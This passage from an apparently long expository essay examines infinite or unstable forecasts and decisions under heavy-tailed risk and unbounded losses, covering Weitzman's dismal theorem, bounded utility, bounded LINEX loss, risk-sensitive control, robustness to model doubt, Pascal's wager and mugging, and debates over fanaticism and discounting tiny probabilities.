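For example, suppose that η = 2, β = 1, and future consumption is 0 with probability q and otherwise the same as today's. The first unit transferred to the future has an infinite price for every positive q. But the best transfer is 6.3 percent of consumption when q is one in a thousand, 0.63 percent when it is one in a million, and 0.063 percent when it is one in a billion. Like a degenerate forecast, the price is the same for all three risks, but the best transfer still depends on the probability. In a similar two-outcome example, Karp found that the best transfer was about as sensitive to the discount rate as to the probability of catastrophe.

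This is a strong objection to using the price as a guide to policy. Millner answers that it assumes a safe way to send consumption to the future. A stockpile that survives any climate would qualify, but cutting emissions doesn't, because carbon dioxide stays in the air so long that very high warming remains possible under many policies.

### When no policy is safe

To see whether the theorem survives when policy only changes the odds, Millner assumes that consumption falls like T^(−γ) at high levels of warming T, and that the probability density of T falls like T^(−g). Spending on emission cuts may raise g and so thin the tail. For η above 1, utility at high T is negative and grows in size like T^(γ(η−1)). Multiplying by the density and integrating, he finds that expected utility is finite only if

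g > 1 + γ(η − 1)

Nordhaus's model has γ = 2, and a widely used model of climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide) implies g = 2. Expected utility is then finite only if η is below 1.5. With steeper damages, for which Millner uses Weitzman's later estimate of γ ≈ 6.7, η must be below 1.15. At the common value of η = 2, expected utility is finite only if emission cuts raise g above 3 with Nordhaus's damages, or above 7.7 with the steeper ones. If some level of spending achieves that, society should spend at least that much. If none does, every policy has an expected utility of minus infinity, so expected utility can't be used to rank them.

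The condition is related to the one for LINEX, because a power-law tail in warming becomes an exponential tail in the log loss Y, with rate (g − 1)/γ. M(s) is then finite only for s below that rate. Weitzman's price depends on M(η), so with g = γ = 2 it is finite for η below 0.5. Expected utility depends on M(η − 1), which raises the threshold by one, to Millner's 1.5. In Weitzman's theorem, the log loss itself has a power-law tail, so M(η) is infinite for every positive η.

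It therefore matters which quantity has the heavy tail, as Nordhaus also stresses. He looked at falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The tail of 1/C, where C is what remains after a fall, resembled a Pareto distribution with an exponent of about 4.2. The log loss then has an exponential tail, and the price is finite for η below 4.2. Nordhaus concluded that the tail was not fat enough for the theorem to apply, since economists rarely observe risk aversion as high as 4.2.

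His data are less reassuring for falls of more than 70 percent, where the estimated exponent is only 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75, and the most extreme observations all come from Liberia. At η = 2, the price is infinite if there is any chance that the true exponent is 2 or less, and this estimate is too rough to rule that out. A national collapse is also an imperfect guide to a global one, in which no unaffected country could send help.

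Millner concedes that his value of g may be too pessimistic, because it describes the warming that the planet would reach after an unlimited time. In a simple model where the oceans warm slowly, warming after t years has an upper limit proportional to the square root of t, however high the climate sensitivity is. But he also doubts the damage formulas, because they leave people consuming something even when the average temperature reaches the boiling point of blood. If consumption instead reaches zero at some finite temperature, any positive probability of reaching that temperature makes expected utility minus infinity when η is 1 or more. The shape of the tail then doesn't matter, and the result depends on how bad zero consumption is.

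### Bounded utility

If utility has a lowest possible value, expected utility can't be minus infinity. *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy*, by Kenneth Arrow and Marcel Priebsch, proposes utility functions with a lower and an upper bound. They link these bounds to Arrow's older hypothesis that relative risk aversion rises with consumption.

A lower bound on utility is not enough to make Weitzman's price finite. If utility is the square root of consumption C, it never falls below zero, but the value of an extra unit of consumption is proportional to C^(−1/2), which has an infinite average when log consumption follows a Student t distribution. Arrow and Priebsch show that if relative risk aversion stays positive as consumption falls to zero, the value of an extra unit becomes infinite. To avoid this, relative risk aversion has to fall to zero as well.

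Even that is not quite enough to keep the value finite. Their counterexample is a utility of C(1 − ln C) at low consumption, which makes the value of an extra unit −ln C, the log loss Y. That value still becomes infinite at zero consumption, but so slowly that its average over the tail is finite whenever the log loss has a finite mean. In effect, the penalty on the log loss is now linear instead of exponential.

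Millner suggests another utility function, in which the value of an extra unit of consumption C is proportional to (ν + C/η)^(−η). A positive ν keeps this value finite even at zero consumption. He tested the function with η = 4 and a very heavy-tailed distribution, the Student t with 1 degree of freedom. The price varied by a factor of about 10^8 as ν went from 0.001 to 1, but hardly changed for ν above 1. He therefore rejects Weitzman's claim that bounding utility only replaces infinity with an arbitrarily large number.

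But the price is insensitive to catastrophe above ν = 1 because destitution is only mildly bad under this function. With ν = 1 and η = 4, an extra unit of consumption is worth only 2.4 times as much to people with nothing as to people at today's level of consumption. With ν = 0.001, it is worth about 4 billion times as much. Someone who finds a ratio of 2.4 implausibly low has to choose a smaller ν, and that choice again determines the price.

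Any bound on utility ensures that sufficiently rare events can't change the ranking of two policies. If the best and worst utilities differ by B, and one policy beats another by Δ in expected utility, then changing outcomes with a total probability below Δ/(2B) can't reverse the ranking. Millner concludes from a general result of this kind that the theorem poses no problem for policy choice. But the probability threshold falls as the bound grows. If B is a million times Δ, an event with a probability of one in a million can still reverse the ranking.

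Millner also shows that bounding each person's utility need not bound society's. He adds up individual utilities of −(v + C)^(−φ), where φ varies across people and follows a gamma distribution. The sum is a moment generating function of φ, which diverges past the usual threshold. If v is 0.1 and the gamma distribution has a scale of 1, social utility is minus infinity whenever consumption C falls below 27 percent of today's level, because a tiny minority with very high φ dominates the sum. However, this result depends on how one compares utility between people. If each person's utility were scaled to run from 0 to 1, the average would also stay between 0 and 1.

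Finally, Millner objects that Weitzman's model ignores population. It averages utility over the people alive, so it treats near-zero consumption as if a full population were still there to endure it. He prefers to subtract a fixed threshold for a life worth adding from average utility, then multiply by the number of people. If population falls like C^θ as consumption C approaches zero, the infinity disappears whenever θ is above η − 1. At η = 2, this only requires population to fall faster than in proportion to consumption. Extinction is then a finite loss, equal to the welfare of the people who would otherwise have lived, which depends on where society sets the threshold.

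## Can the forecast be made finite and useful again?

A floor under consumption made Weitzman's price finite, but the price then depended on the floor. A forecaster repairing a degenerate forecast faces a similar tradeoff. She can limit the outcome or the loss, choose a gentler penalty, or treat the penalty's steepness as a measure of how little she trusts her own model. Most of these repairs give a finite number, but the limit she picks often affects that number more than her evidence does.

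### A cap on the outcome

Take the Pareto outcome with minimum 1 and exponent 2 again, whose mean is 2 and whose LINEX forecast is infinite. Suppose the forecaster drops all outcomes above a cap c. If ac is large, nearly all of M(a) comes from outcomes just below the cap, and

f* ≈ c − (1/a) ln(ac³/2)

| Cap | Chance of an outcome above the cap | Mean after capping | f* at a = 0.05 | f* at a = 1 |
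|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.98 | 2.3 | 87 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 2.00 | 661 | 980 |

At a = 1, raising the cap from 100 to 1,000 changes the mean by less than 1 percent but adds 893 to the forecast. Counting outcomes above the cap as equal to it, instead of dropping them, makes little difference and would give forecasts of 91 and 986 at the two caps.

The forecast depends much more on the cap than on her beliefs about the outcomes below it. If the exponent were 4 instead of 2, an outcome above 10 would be a hundred times rarer, but with a cap of 100 the forecast would fall only from 87 to 78. Lowering the cap to 91 would have the same effect.

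A gentler penalty helps only if the cap is low enough. At a = 0.05, a cap of 100 gives a sensible forecast of 2.3, but a cap of 1,000 gives 661, because exp(ac) is then far larger than c³. A cap is therefore a good remedy when there is some reason for its value beyond making the forecast finite, such as the fact that a house can't sell for a negative price. Otherwise, the forecaster should publish the cap with the forecast.

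### A cap on the loss

The loss can have a ceiling instead. In 2001, D. Wen and M. S. Levy proposed a bounded version of LINEX loss under the name BLINEX. If L is the LINEX loss and B the ceiling, its simplest form is

bounded loss = L/(1 + L/B)

When L is small compared with B, the bounded loss is almost equal to L. As L grows, the bounded loss approaches B but never reaches it.

The expected loss now lies between 0 and B for every distribution, and a best forecast always exists. As f goes to plus or minus infinity, the error for every outcome grows without limit and the expected loss approaches B. At any finite f the expected loss is below B, and it changes continuously with f, so it reaches its minimum at some finite f. More than one forecast may reach that minimum, because the bounded curve is no longer convex.

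Pettit and Islam (2013), in *Bayesian sample size determination for the bounded linex loss function*, say that one advantage of BLINEX is that one can always calculate it. They use it to choose a sample size when each observation costs the same, and they have to find the answer by simulation. Simulation is safer here than for LINEX forecasts because no single draw can add more than B to the total.

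For the Pareto outcome at a = 1, an underprediction costs nearly B once it is larger than ln B, and each unit of overprediction costs about 1. The expected loss is roughly B/(f + ln B)² + f, which is smallest at

f* ≈ (2B)^(1/3) − ln B

This gives about 112 when B is one million and about 1,239 when B is one billion. The forecast still depends on the ceiling, but raising the ceiling a thousandfold raises the forecast only elevenfold. As with van Dantzig's dikes, the forecast doesn't depend on how the probability is spread over outcomes far above it.

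Increasing the steepness a also no longer makes the penalty for underprediction grow without limit; only increasing B does. With B at one million, raising a from 1 to 10 lowers the Pareto forecast to about 57, because a also sets the penalty for each unit of overprediction. If a keeps growing while B stays fixed, the penalty for every miss in either direction approaches B. The best forecast of a yes-or-no event then approaches 0 if the event is less likely than not.

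At intermediate settings, the bounded loss separates likely events from unlikely ones only crudely. With a = 1,000 and B = 1,000,000, the forecast is close to 1 for any event more probable than about 0.1 percent and close to 0 for anything rarer.

A company's owners can lose no more than they invested, which sets a natural limit on the loss. For a city or a whole society, B is the loss from the worst thing that could happen to it, which is as hard to estimate as Weitzman's λ.

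### A moderate penalty

The forecaster could also keep LINEX loss and choose a smaller a. Cressie's recipe for matching the 97th percentile sets a = 3.76/σ. His derivation passes through an approximation in which the safety margin is

(1/a) ln(1 + a²σ²/2)

This approximation requires aσ to be small, although Cressie says it requires a small variance. His recipe sets aσ to 3.76 for every river, however predictable. The approximate margin is then 0.56σ, while the exact margin for a normal distribution is 1.88σ. For the Red River, that is 2.8 feet instead of 9.4. Cressie still arrives at 1.88σ because he next replaces ln(1 + x) with x. This is a poor approximation when x is about 7, but for a normal distribution the two errors cancel exactly.

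Setting a = 3.76/σ gives the 97th percentile when the crest is normally distributed, but not in general. If the crest is uniformly distributed, the forecast is 1.05σ above the mean, which is about the 80th percentile. If it follows an exponential distribution or a Gumbel distribution, a common model for yearly flood peaks, the forecast is infinite. Cressie acknowledges that the calibration would improve if one knew the moment generating function. A forecaster who wants the 97th percentile can also report it directly.

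*Focused Information Criteria* (2026) suggests using LINEX loss to choose between statistical models when underestimating high water is worse than overestimating it. The paper multiplies the error by the square root of the number of observations before applying the exponential. This keeps the asymmetry from fading as the estimates improve, but a sample a hundred times as large also makes the penalty per foot ten times as steep. Like Cressie's recipe, this makes the parameter *a* depend on more than costs.

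Dixit and colleagues know of no general recommendation for choosing a. They show that picking the value with the lowest average loss fails because LINEX loss shrinks to zero as a does, whatever the error, so the search always ends near a = 0. Instead, they plot a curve that combines the number and size of overpredictions and underpredictions, and look for an elbow beyond which a steeper penalty achieves little more. For home values in New Jersey, the curve had two candidate elbows, at 0.6 and 1.1 in their units, which put the forecasts at about the 85th and 99th percentiles on average. The same a gave different percentiles in different counties. When they left income and other explanatory variables out of the model, the elbow came at so large a value that the forecasts would have been far too high. The method is based on how the forecasts respond to a and does not account for how much money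 a seller loses when a house is underpriced.

They also try power divergence loss, which depends on the ratio of the forecast to the outcome. Its best forecast is a power mean,

f* = (E[Y^m])^(1/m)

where m sets the asymmetry. This is finite for a lognormal outcome at every m, so it avoids the infinite LINEX forecast. But the settings they consider for New Jersey correspond to m = 23 and m = 39. At m = 23, a lognormal outcome with a median of 1 and a log variance of 1 gets a forecast of about 99,000, and a Pareto outcome gets an infinite one if its exponent is 23 or less.

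The people who bear the losses are a better source for a, and Cain and Janssen asked an estate agent. It helps to ask about errors of several sizes. At a = 0.4 per foot, the loss from an underprediction is 3.9 times the loss from an overprediction for errors of 5 feet, 16 times for 10 feet and 425 times for 20 feet. If a town accepts the ratio of 3.9 but finds 425 absurd, no value of a describes its losses, and it needs another loss function.

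### Worst cases that keep some of the probabilities

Cressie mentions a compromise that, unlike minimax, uses the probabilities. The forecaster multiplies the loss from each outcome by its probability and picks the forecast whose largest product is smallest. For a yes-or-no event with a probability of 1 percent and a = 10, this rule gives a forecast of 0.421, compared with 0.540 from minimizing expected loss and 0.770 from minimax.

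The compromise uses p, but its forecast still approaches 1 as a grows. If the outcome has a heavy upper tail, the loss times the density has no largest value, so the rule can't rank forecasts. For continuous outcomes, the answer also changes if the forecaster describes the same beliefs on another scale, such as the logarithm of the crest, because the density changes.

The relative-entropy formula, in which f* is the largest value of (mean of Y under Q) − H(Q|P)/a, gives a more coherent compromise. To see why it holds, let P_a be the distribution that multiplies the probability of each outcome y by exp(ay)/M(a). Writing out the logarithms in the relative entropy gives

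H(Q|P) = H(Q|P_a) + a × (mean of Y under Q) − ln M(a)

Dividing by a and rearranging,

(mean of Y under Q) − H(Q|P)/a = f* − H(Q|P_a)/a

Relative entropy is never negative, so the left-hand side reaches its maximum, f*, when Q is P_a.

So a can also be read as the forecaster's distrust of her own model. For the Red River at a = 0.4, the distribution P_a is normal with the same standard deviation and a mean of 59 feet. Its relative entropy is 2, so she subtracts 2/0.4 = 5 feet and reports 54. For a yes-or-no event, P_a multiplies the odds by exp(a), which turns a probability of 1 percent into 2.7 percent at a = 1 and 99.6 percent at a = 10. Ordinary doubts about a 1 percent estimate therefore can't justify a = 10.

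The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent have developed this reading since around 2000. In *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (2023), they separate doubt about a model's account of the outcomes given its parameters from doubt about one's beliefs about those parameters. A single value of a combines the two. A hydrologist who accepts normal errors but is unsure of their standard deviation could use a decision rule that takes the worst case over a limited set of beliefs. If she allows any standard deviation from 4 to 6 feet, the highest forecast at a = 0.4 is 56.2 feet, whereas averaging over a gamma belief about the precision made it infinite. But if she allows up to 10 feet, the forecast rises to 69 feet, so the rule amounts to capping the standard deviation, and the forecast still depends on the cap.

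Distrusting the distribution can't make the forecast finite and useful again if the tail is heavy. For the earlier uncapped Pareto outcome with a mean of 2, let Q give 99.9 percent weight to the original distribution and 0.1 percent to that distribution restricted to outcomes above one million. The relative entropy of Q is less than 0.03, yet its mean is 2,002. Raising the threshold increases the mean without limit, while the relative entropy grows only with the logarithm of the threshold.

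Measuring the departure by Wasserstein distance doesn't help in general either. In its simplest form, this is the average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Sadana and colleagues point out that the worst f* within a fixed Wasserstein distance is infinite, because moving a tiny probability very far adds little to the average but increases M(a) enormously. They use a version that limits how far any piece of probability can move. If no outcome can move by more than r, the forecast can rise by at most r.

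### Neurotic breakdown

Engineers encounter the same infinity in *risk-sensitive control*, which guards against bad outcomes by choosing actions to minimize (1/a) ln E[exp(aC)], where C is the total cost of running the system. Peter Whittle described the problem as a game in which nature picks the disturbances. *Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control* (Moehle, 2021) summarizes nature's choice as a trade-off between pessimism and plausibility. Increasing a gives plausibility less weight.

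The lecture notes *Risk Sensitive Utility* work through an example with one step. An object is at distance x from its target. The controller moves it by u towards the target, and a normal disturbance w with variance Σ is then added to its position. The cost is

C = [Ru² + S(x − u + w)²]/2

where R is the price of effort and S the price of missing the target. The best move is

u = Sx/(S + R − aΣSR)

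With R = S = Σ = 1, a controller that minimizes the average cost moves the object halfway. The move increases to two thirds of the way at a = 0.5 and approaches the full distance as a approaches 1. At a = 1 and above, every move has an infinite cost. Whittle calls this *neurotic breakdown*.

The disturbance has a light tail, but the cost contains its square, and the square of a normal variable has a tail that falls roughly exponentially. M(a) is therefore finite only up to a threshold, 1/(SΣ). In the game, the harm from a larger disturbance then grows faster than its implausibility, so nature has no reason to stop at any finite value. (The notes place the breakdown at a = 2 in this example, where the formula for u has a zero denominator, but the average of exp(aC) is already infinite at 1. The exact condition in Stanford University's *Linear Exponential Quadratic Regulator* agrees with the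 lower value.)

Below the threshold, a moderate a can be a good bargain. The Stanford University slides compare three controllers for a chain of connected parts, designed with a = 0, 1.25 and 2:

| a used in the design | Average cost | Standard deviation of cost | Risk-adjusted cost at a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.320 | 0.387 | 1.062 |
| 1.25 | 0.335 | 0.354 | 0.792 |
| 2 | 0.386 | 0.348 | 0.735 |

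Going from 0 to 1.25 raises the average loss by less than 5 percent and cuts the risk-adjusted loss by a quarter. Going from 1.25 to 2 adds another 15 percent to the average loss and reduces the risk-adjusted loss by much less.

A designer can't rely on the size of the risk-adjusted cost to tell whether breakdown is close. In the one-step example, suppose the object starts on target, so all the cost comes from the disturbance. At a = 0.9 the risk-adjusted cost is 1.28 and the average cost is 0.5, a gap that looks like ordinary caution. But if the true variance of the disturbance is 12 percent larger than she assumed, the risk-adjusted cost is infinite.

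### Letting the data limit the distrust

If a represents distrust of the model, evidence can limit it. In *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing with Filtering* (2002), Hansen, Sargent and Wang use *detection error probabilities* to choose a for an economic planner who regards her model as only an approximation. A detection error probability is the chance that the best statistical test misjudges whether a sample came from P or from the pessimistic alternative P_a, when each is equally likely beforehand. It is one half if the two distributions are identical and close to zero if they are easy to tell apart. The planner accepts only values of a that keep this probability reasonably high, such as 10 percent, because otherwise her own data would already have let her reject the alternative.

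For n independent normal observations with standard deviation σ, the detection error probability is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below −aσ√n/2. The hydrologist's a = 0.4 fails badly. With ten past crests, the statistician would mistake a mean of 59 feet for one of 49 less than once in a thousand times. Setting the error to 10 percent instead gives a = 2.56/(σ√n), and the forecast becomes

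f* = μ + 1.28σ/√n

The safety margin is now 1.28 standard errors of the mean. With ten observations, a is 0.16 per foot and the forecast is 51.0 feet. With a hundred, a is 0.05 per foot and the forecast is 49.6 feet.

The method also works for a yes-or-no event with a long enough record. If the event has a probability of 1 percent and the record covers 100 trials, an error of about 10 percent allows a = 1.65. The pessimistic probability is then 5 percent and the forecast is 0.025. A reader could take 0.025 as a cautious estimate of the probability without being badly misled.

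In *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics* (2010), Hansen and Sargent recommend the same test for keeping the amount of distrust plausible. The test can also make a large *a* look more reasonable. *Doubts or Variability?*, a QuantEcon lecture on asset prices, reports a 2009 result by Barillas and colleagues that modest doubts about the model can affect choices and prices in the same way as very high risk aversion. If so, a high price for safety may show how much investors would pay for a better model rather than for a steadier economy.

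This method doesn't measure the cost of a flood, so it can't replace a penalty that does. The a it produces shrinks as data accumulate, but it would be the same for a river beside a city as for one beside an empty field. The method is also weakest when evidence is scarce. With no observations, the detection error probability is one half for every alternative, so the method puts no limit on a. Even with 100 observations, the statistician in the heavy-tailed example above would have at least a 45 percent chance of confusing the distribution whose mean is 2 with the one whose mean is 2,002.

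### Publishing the distribution

A forecaster who can publish her whole predictive distribution doesn't have to choose a value for *a*. Cressie observes that environmental questions come from many stakeholders, and that a full distribution can be used to answer all of them. Given the distribution for the Red River, a town with a steep penalty and a farmer with a mild one can each compute their own forecasts, and an engineer can read off the chance that water will top the levees.

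A single forecast can't serve all three, even if they agree on the loss function. Cressie warns that applying a function to the best forecast of Y generally doesn't give the best forecast of that function of Y. Under squared error, for example, the best forecast of Y² exceeds the square of the mean by the variance. Someone whose damage depends on the square of the water's depth would therefore underestimate the expected damage by squaring a published mean depth.

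A published table of percentiles up to 99.9 is compatible with both a finite and an infinite M(a), so a user with exponential losses still has to assume a shape for the tail beyond it. But she can see which part of her answer comes from the forecaster's evidence and which from her own assumption. If there is room for only one number, the forecaster can print the loss function, the value of a and any cap beside it, or follow a familiar convention, such as a fixed percentile.

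Users who receive probabilities still have to weigh the two errors, and may do so without noticing. Cressie points out that acting only when the chance of an event reaches 50 percent means treating both errors as equally bad. Under that rule, a town with 51-foot levees and a 34 percent chance of a higher crest would not evacuate. If a needless evacuation is a tenth as bad for the town as failing to evacuate before a flood, it should evacuate whenever the chance of a flood is above 9 percent.

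## Do unbounded stakes ruin the decision as well as the figure?

Readers can interpret a published probability however bad the outcome would be. But a town still has to choose what to do, and the size of the possible loss affects that choice instead of the forecast. If the loss is large enough, the town will make the same choice at almost any probability.

### The threshold for acting

Suppose a precaution costs C and fully prevents a loss L, which would otherwise happen with probability p. Paying for it costs C whatever happens, while doing without it has an expected loss of pL. A town that minimizes expected loss therefore pays when

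p > C/L

A $10 million precaution against the $3.6 billion of damage at Grand Forks would have a threshold of 0.28 percent. If the loss were $1 trillion, the threshold would be one in 100,000, and it approaches zero as L grows without bound. In the limit, the town pays for the precaution whether the published probability is 50 percent or one in a billion.

If the loss L is very large but finite, the threshold is small but positive. Losses are *unbounded* if each possible loss is finite but there is no largest one. Then, for any given positive probability, some possible loss is big enough to justify the precaution. An infinite loss is worse than every finite one, and multiplying it by a probability doesn't give a useful answer.

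Very large stakes mostly call for careful estimates. Kent (2026), in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, recalls a debate about whether particle colliders might set off a reaction that destroys the Earth. An upper bound of 2 in 100,000 on the probability was too weak to be reassuring, because it allows for about 100,000 expected deaths among people now alive, and very roughly 10^13 if one counts future people. This doesn't show that the colliders were dangerous, since the true probability could be far below the bound. Before being swayed by a large product of probability and impact, Kent wants a lower bound on the probability, an upper bound on the impact and a search for other hypotheses whose product is as large.

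Acting on a small probability can be reasonable. The forum post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that wearing a seat belt is sensible but denies that this justifies arbitrary sacrifices at odds of one in a million. One reason for the difference is that wearing a seat belt takes almost no effort, so C is small and the threshold C/L is low.

### Infinite losses

Now let L be infinite. A town faces a 50 percent chance of the loss, and a barrier costing C would cut that to 0.1 percent. The expected loss is infinite with or without the barrier, because 0.1 percent of infinity is still infinity. By this measure the barrier is no better than doing nothing, and every option that leaves any risk has the same expected loss.

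Philosophers know this problem from Pascal's wager. Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that a rational person should try to believe in God, because belief brings an infinite reward if God exists and everything else at stake is finite. Any positive probability of God's existence then makes the expected value of belief infinite. *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (Hájek, 2003) shows that the conclusion doesn't follow even if one grants all the premises. Someone who tries to believe only if a coin lands heads, or only if they win a lottery, also has an infinite expected reward. So does someone who goes for a beer, since they might end up a believer anyway. Because every action has some chance of leading to belief, every action has the same infinite expected value, and Pascal's argument gives no reason to choose one over another.

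The philosopher George Schlesinger proposed breaking the tie by choosing the option with the best chance of the infinite reward. For the town, this means choosing the option with the lowest probability of the infinite loss. Hájek shows that this ranking can also be built into the arithmetic with *surreal numbers*, which include an infinite number ω whose half is smaller than ω. The town's expected losses are then 0.5ω without the barrier and C + 0.001ω with it, so building the barrier has the lower expected loss.

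Hájek objects that 2ω is better than ω, so salvation would no longer be the best thing possible, contrary to what Pascal believed. Bartha (2007) argues in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* that representing utility differently removes this worry too. A town can ignore the objection anyway, because it doesn't have to claim that its loss is the worst conceivable.

The repair creates a different problem for the town. Any reduction in the risk, however small, is now worth any finite sum, even a cut from 0.1 percent to 0.0999 percent. The town's decision depends on the probabilities again but ignores the budget.

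The other side may also have infinite stakes. Denis Diderot pointed out that Pascal considered only one god. A defender can reply that the wager still favours believing in some god over believing in none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* answers that an infinite reward could come from something that works whatever one believes, such as a supreme pleasure machine, and that a god might punish those who wager for him and reward those who don't.

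Suppose building the town's barrier has a probability r of causing some other infinite loss. If the barrier cuts the original risk by 49.9 percentage points, r would have to be very large to change the decision. If it cuts the risk by one part in a trillion, nobody can say whether r is larger or smaller than that reduction. An exact tie would be a coincidence, so one option is probably better, but the town has no way to find out which.

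Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, suggest that this may matter less in practice than it seems, because whatever helps our descendants flourish probably also gives them the best chance of achieving anything infinitely good. Even so, the reasons for ordinary choices would become very odd. The main reason not to smoke might be that you could live long enough for someone to discover a way to give you infinite value, and avoiding lung cancer would be a minor consideration.

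### Finite promises without a limit

Excluding infinite values doesn't remove the difficulty. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) is a dialogue in which an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, who gives the mugger one chance in 10 quadrillion of having magical powers and keeping his word. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, so Pascal would give up one happy day for an expected 100. Because he values happy days without limit, he hands over the wallet.

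He could have replied that a promise becomes less credible as it grows. Earlier in the dialogue, he says he might trust the mugger to repay 100 livres but doubts that the man even has 20,000. If credibility falls faster than the promise rises, a bigger promise doesn't help the mugger. Whether M(a) was finite likewise depended on whether the tail of the distribution shrank faster than an exponential grew. But Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, the post that named the problem, argues that the stakes can grow much faster than their probability shrinks. It takes only a few symbols to write 10^(10^100), and it is hard to see what evidence could justify giving a promise that large a correspondingly small probability.

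Pascal could also reply that keeping his wallet might bring an equally vast reward from someone else. This reply works if he has no more reason to expect a reward for paying than for refusing. However, the mugger's promise is slight evidence that paying will be rewarded, and with stakes this large, that is enough to give paying the higher expected value.

### Fanaticism and its alternatives

Pascal's willingness to pay is an example of *fanaticism*, the view that any probability, however small, of a large enough gain is better than a sure moderate good. In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) states the version for losses, which is that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse. For the threshold C/L, this means that for any cost C and any positive p, a large enough finite L justifies the precaution.

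Wilkinson (2022) accepts this view in *In defense of fanaticism*. In one of his examples, $2,000 can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. He thinks the research is the better choice, even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100. To those who find this absurd, he replies that people judge small probabilities badly. In one experiment, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss. This result is a good reason to distrust our intuitions about a 1 percent chance, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about 1 in 10^100.

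A better argument for fanaticism proceeds in small steps. Beckstead and Thomas imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the reward by ten and lowers its probability by 0.1 percent. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket gives 10^50,000 years with probability less than one in 10^21.

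Someone who accepts every swap, and thinks the last ticket better than the first, is a fanatic (Beckstead and Thomas say "reckless"). Someone who rejects some swap no matter how large the reward is timid, because they let a slight drop in probability outweigh any possible gain. The only other option is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last isn't better than the first, which makes "better than" intransitive.

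Wilkinson argues that rejecting fanaticism also leads to a strange attitude to evidence. Suppose an anti-fanatic prefers saving one life for certain to a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number of lives. Suppose he also cares about the total value in all of history and is uncertain how much of it there was in the ancient Indus Valley. If this uncertainty follows a Cauchy distribution (a Student t with 1 degree of freedom) with a scale of at least a million lives, then a gamble with a large enough prize gives the total a better chance than the sure thing of reaching any given level. That is a compelling reason to prefer the gamble. Yet he knows that if he resolved all his uncertainty about the Indus Valley, he would prefer the sure thing again, whatever he learned.

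The example needs a very heavy tail, since a Cauchy distribution has no mean. Fanatics have a similar problem with the St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, for an infinite expected value. A fanatic who maximizes expected value and holds one such gamble knows that once she sees its result, she will want to exchange it for a fresh one. But before seeing it, she has no reason to prefer the other gamble to her own. Beckstead and Thomas show that fanatics face a version of this problem even if they reject expected utility theory, provided their preferences are transitive. They must deny either that gamble A is better than gamble B if A is better than each of B's possible results, or that A is at least as good as B if A turns out at least as well in every case. So Wilkinson's argument doesn't settle the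 matter, because both sides have the problem of knowing in advance that they will change their minds.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. The usual case for maximizing expected value is that it does well on average over many choices, but Monton points out that a person lives only once and may never see that average. Wilkinson replies that moral choices are different, because many people make them and their gains and losses average out across the world. This reply is less convincing for a catastrophe that would end civilization, since there would be no later choices to make up for it.

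Another reason to ignore tiny probabilities, given in Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, is that evidence is often too coarse to determine them. That is true, but if the evidence can't distinguish 10^−10 from 10^−20, it doesn't favor zero either.

The simplest rule, to ignore every outcome below some probability, fails when outcomes are described precisely. If flood crests are specified to a thousandth of an inch, every possible crest has a tiny probability, and the town would ignore them all. Pruss (2022) avoids this by trimming the ends of the distribution. For a chosen threshold ε, the worst outcomes, with a total probability of ε, count as no worse than the point where that tail begins.

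A town must also decide which period the probability refers to. A risk of one in a million per day is below a threshold of one in 100,000, but over a century it adds up to 3.6 percent. Pruss thinks trimming can answer this objection. It can if the town trims the distribution for the whole century rather than for each day, but then the town needs a reason for choosing a century.

Discounting gives bizarre results near the threshold. A disaster that would kill billions but whose probability is slightly below the threshold would matter less than an accident that would kill one person but whose probability is slightly above it. Wilkinson shows that anti-fanatics can avoid this oversensitivity only if they accept that multiplying all the stakes by the same number can reverse their ranking of two gambles. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any precise discounting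 procedure either gives similarly fanatical verdicts or leads to circular preferences. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that someone who gives a possibility zero probability will never take any bet on it. A town that rounded a risk down to zero would therefore refuse even a one-dollar precaution against it.

### Limiting how bad a loss can be

Anti-fanatics can also bound utility, as some economists do in climate models. If no loss counts for more than B, the threshold for acting never falls below C/B. A bound also avoids the trouble with the St Petersburg gamble.

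The drawback of bounding the stakes is that very large disasters count as almost equally bad. Suppose a planner scores the badness of N billion deaths as 1 − exp(−N), which never exceeds 1. Two billion deaths then score 0.865, so she would rather take an 86 percent chance of any number of deaths, however large, than accept two billion for certain. Beckstead and Thomas find this willingness to take risks especially implausible when the outcomes are terrible.

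Her choices would also depend on events she can't affect. If five billion people were certain to die on a distant planet, preventing a billion deaths here would count for only 1/148 as much as it otherwise would. She could reply that the bound should be much higher, so that these oddities arise only in disasters far larger than any possible on Earth, but a higher bound also lowers C/B.

Even when value is bounded, a long shot can be the better choice. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose records show a long and happy past, so the total value of history is already close to its upper bound. A modest benefit for everyone alive would then add almost nothing. A policy that would help a few people only in the unlikely event that earlier historians faked the records could be worth more, because history would then have gone much less well and its value would be further below the bound.

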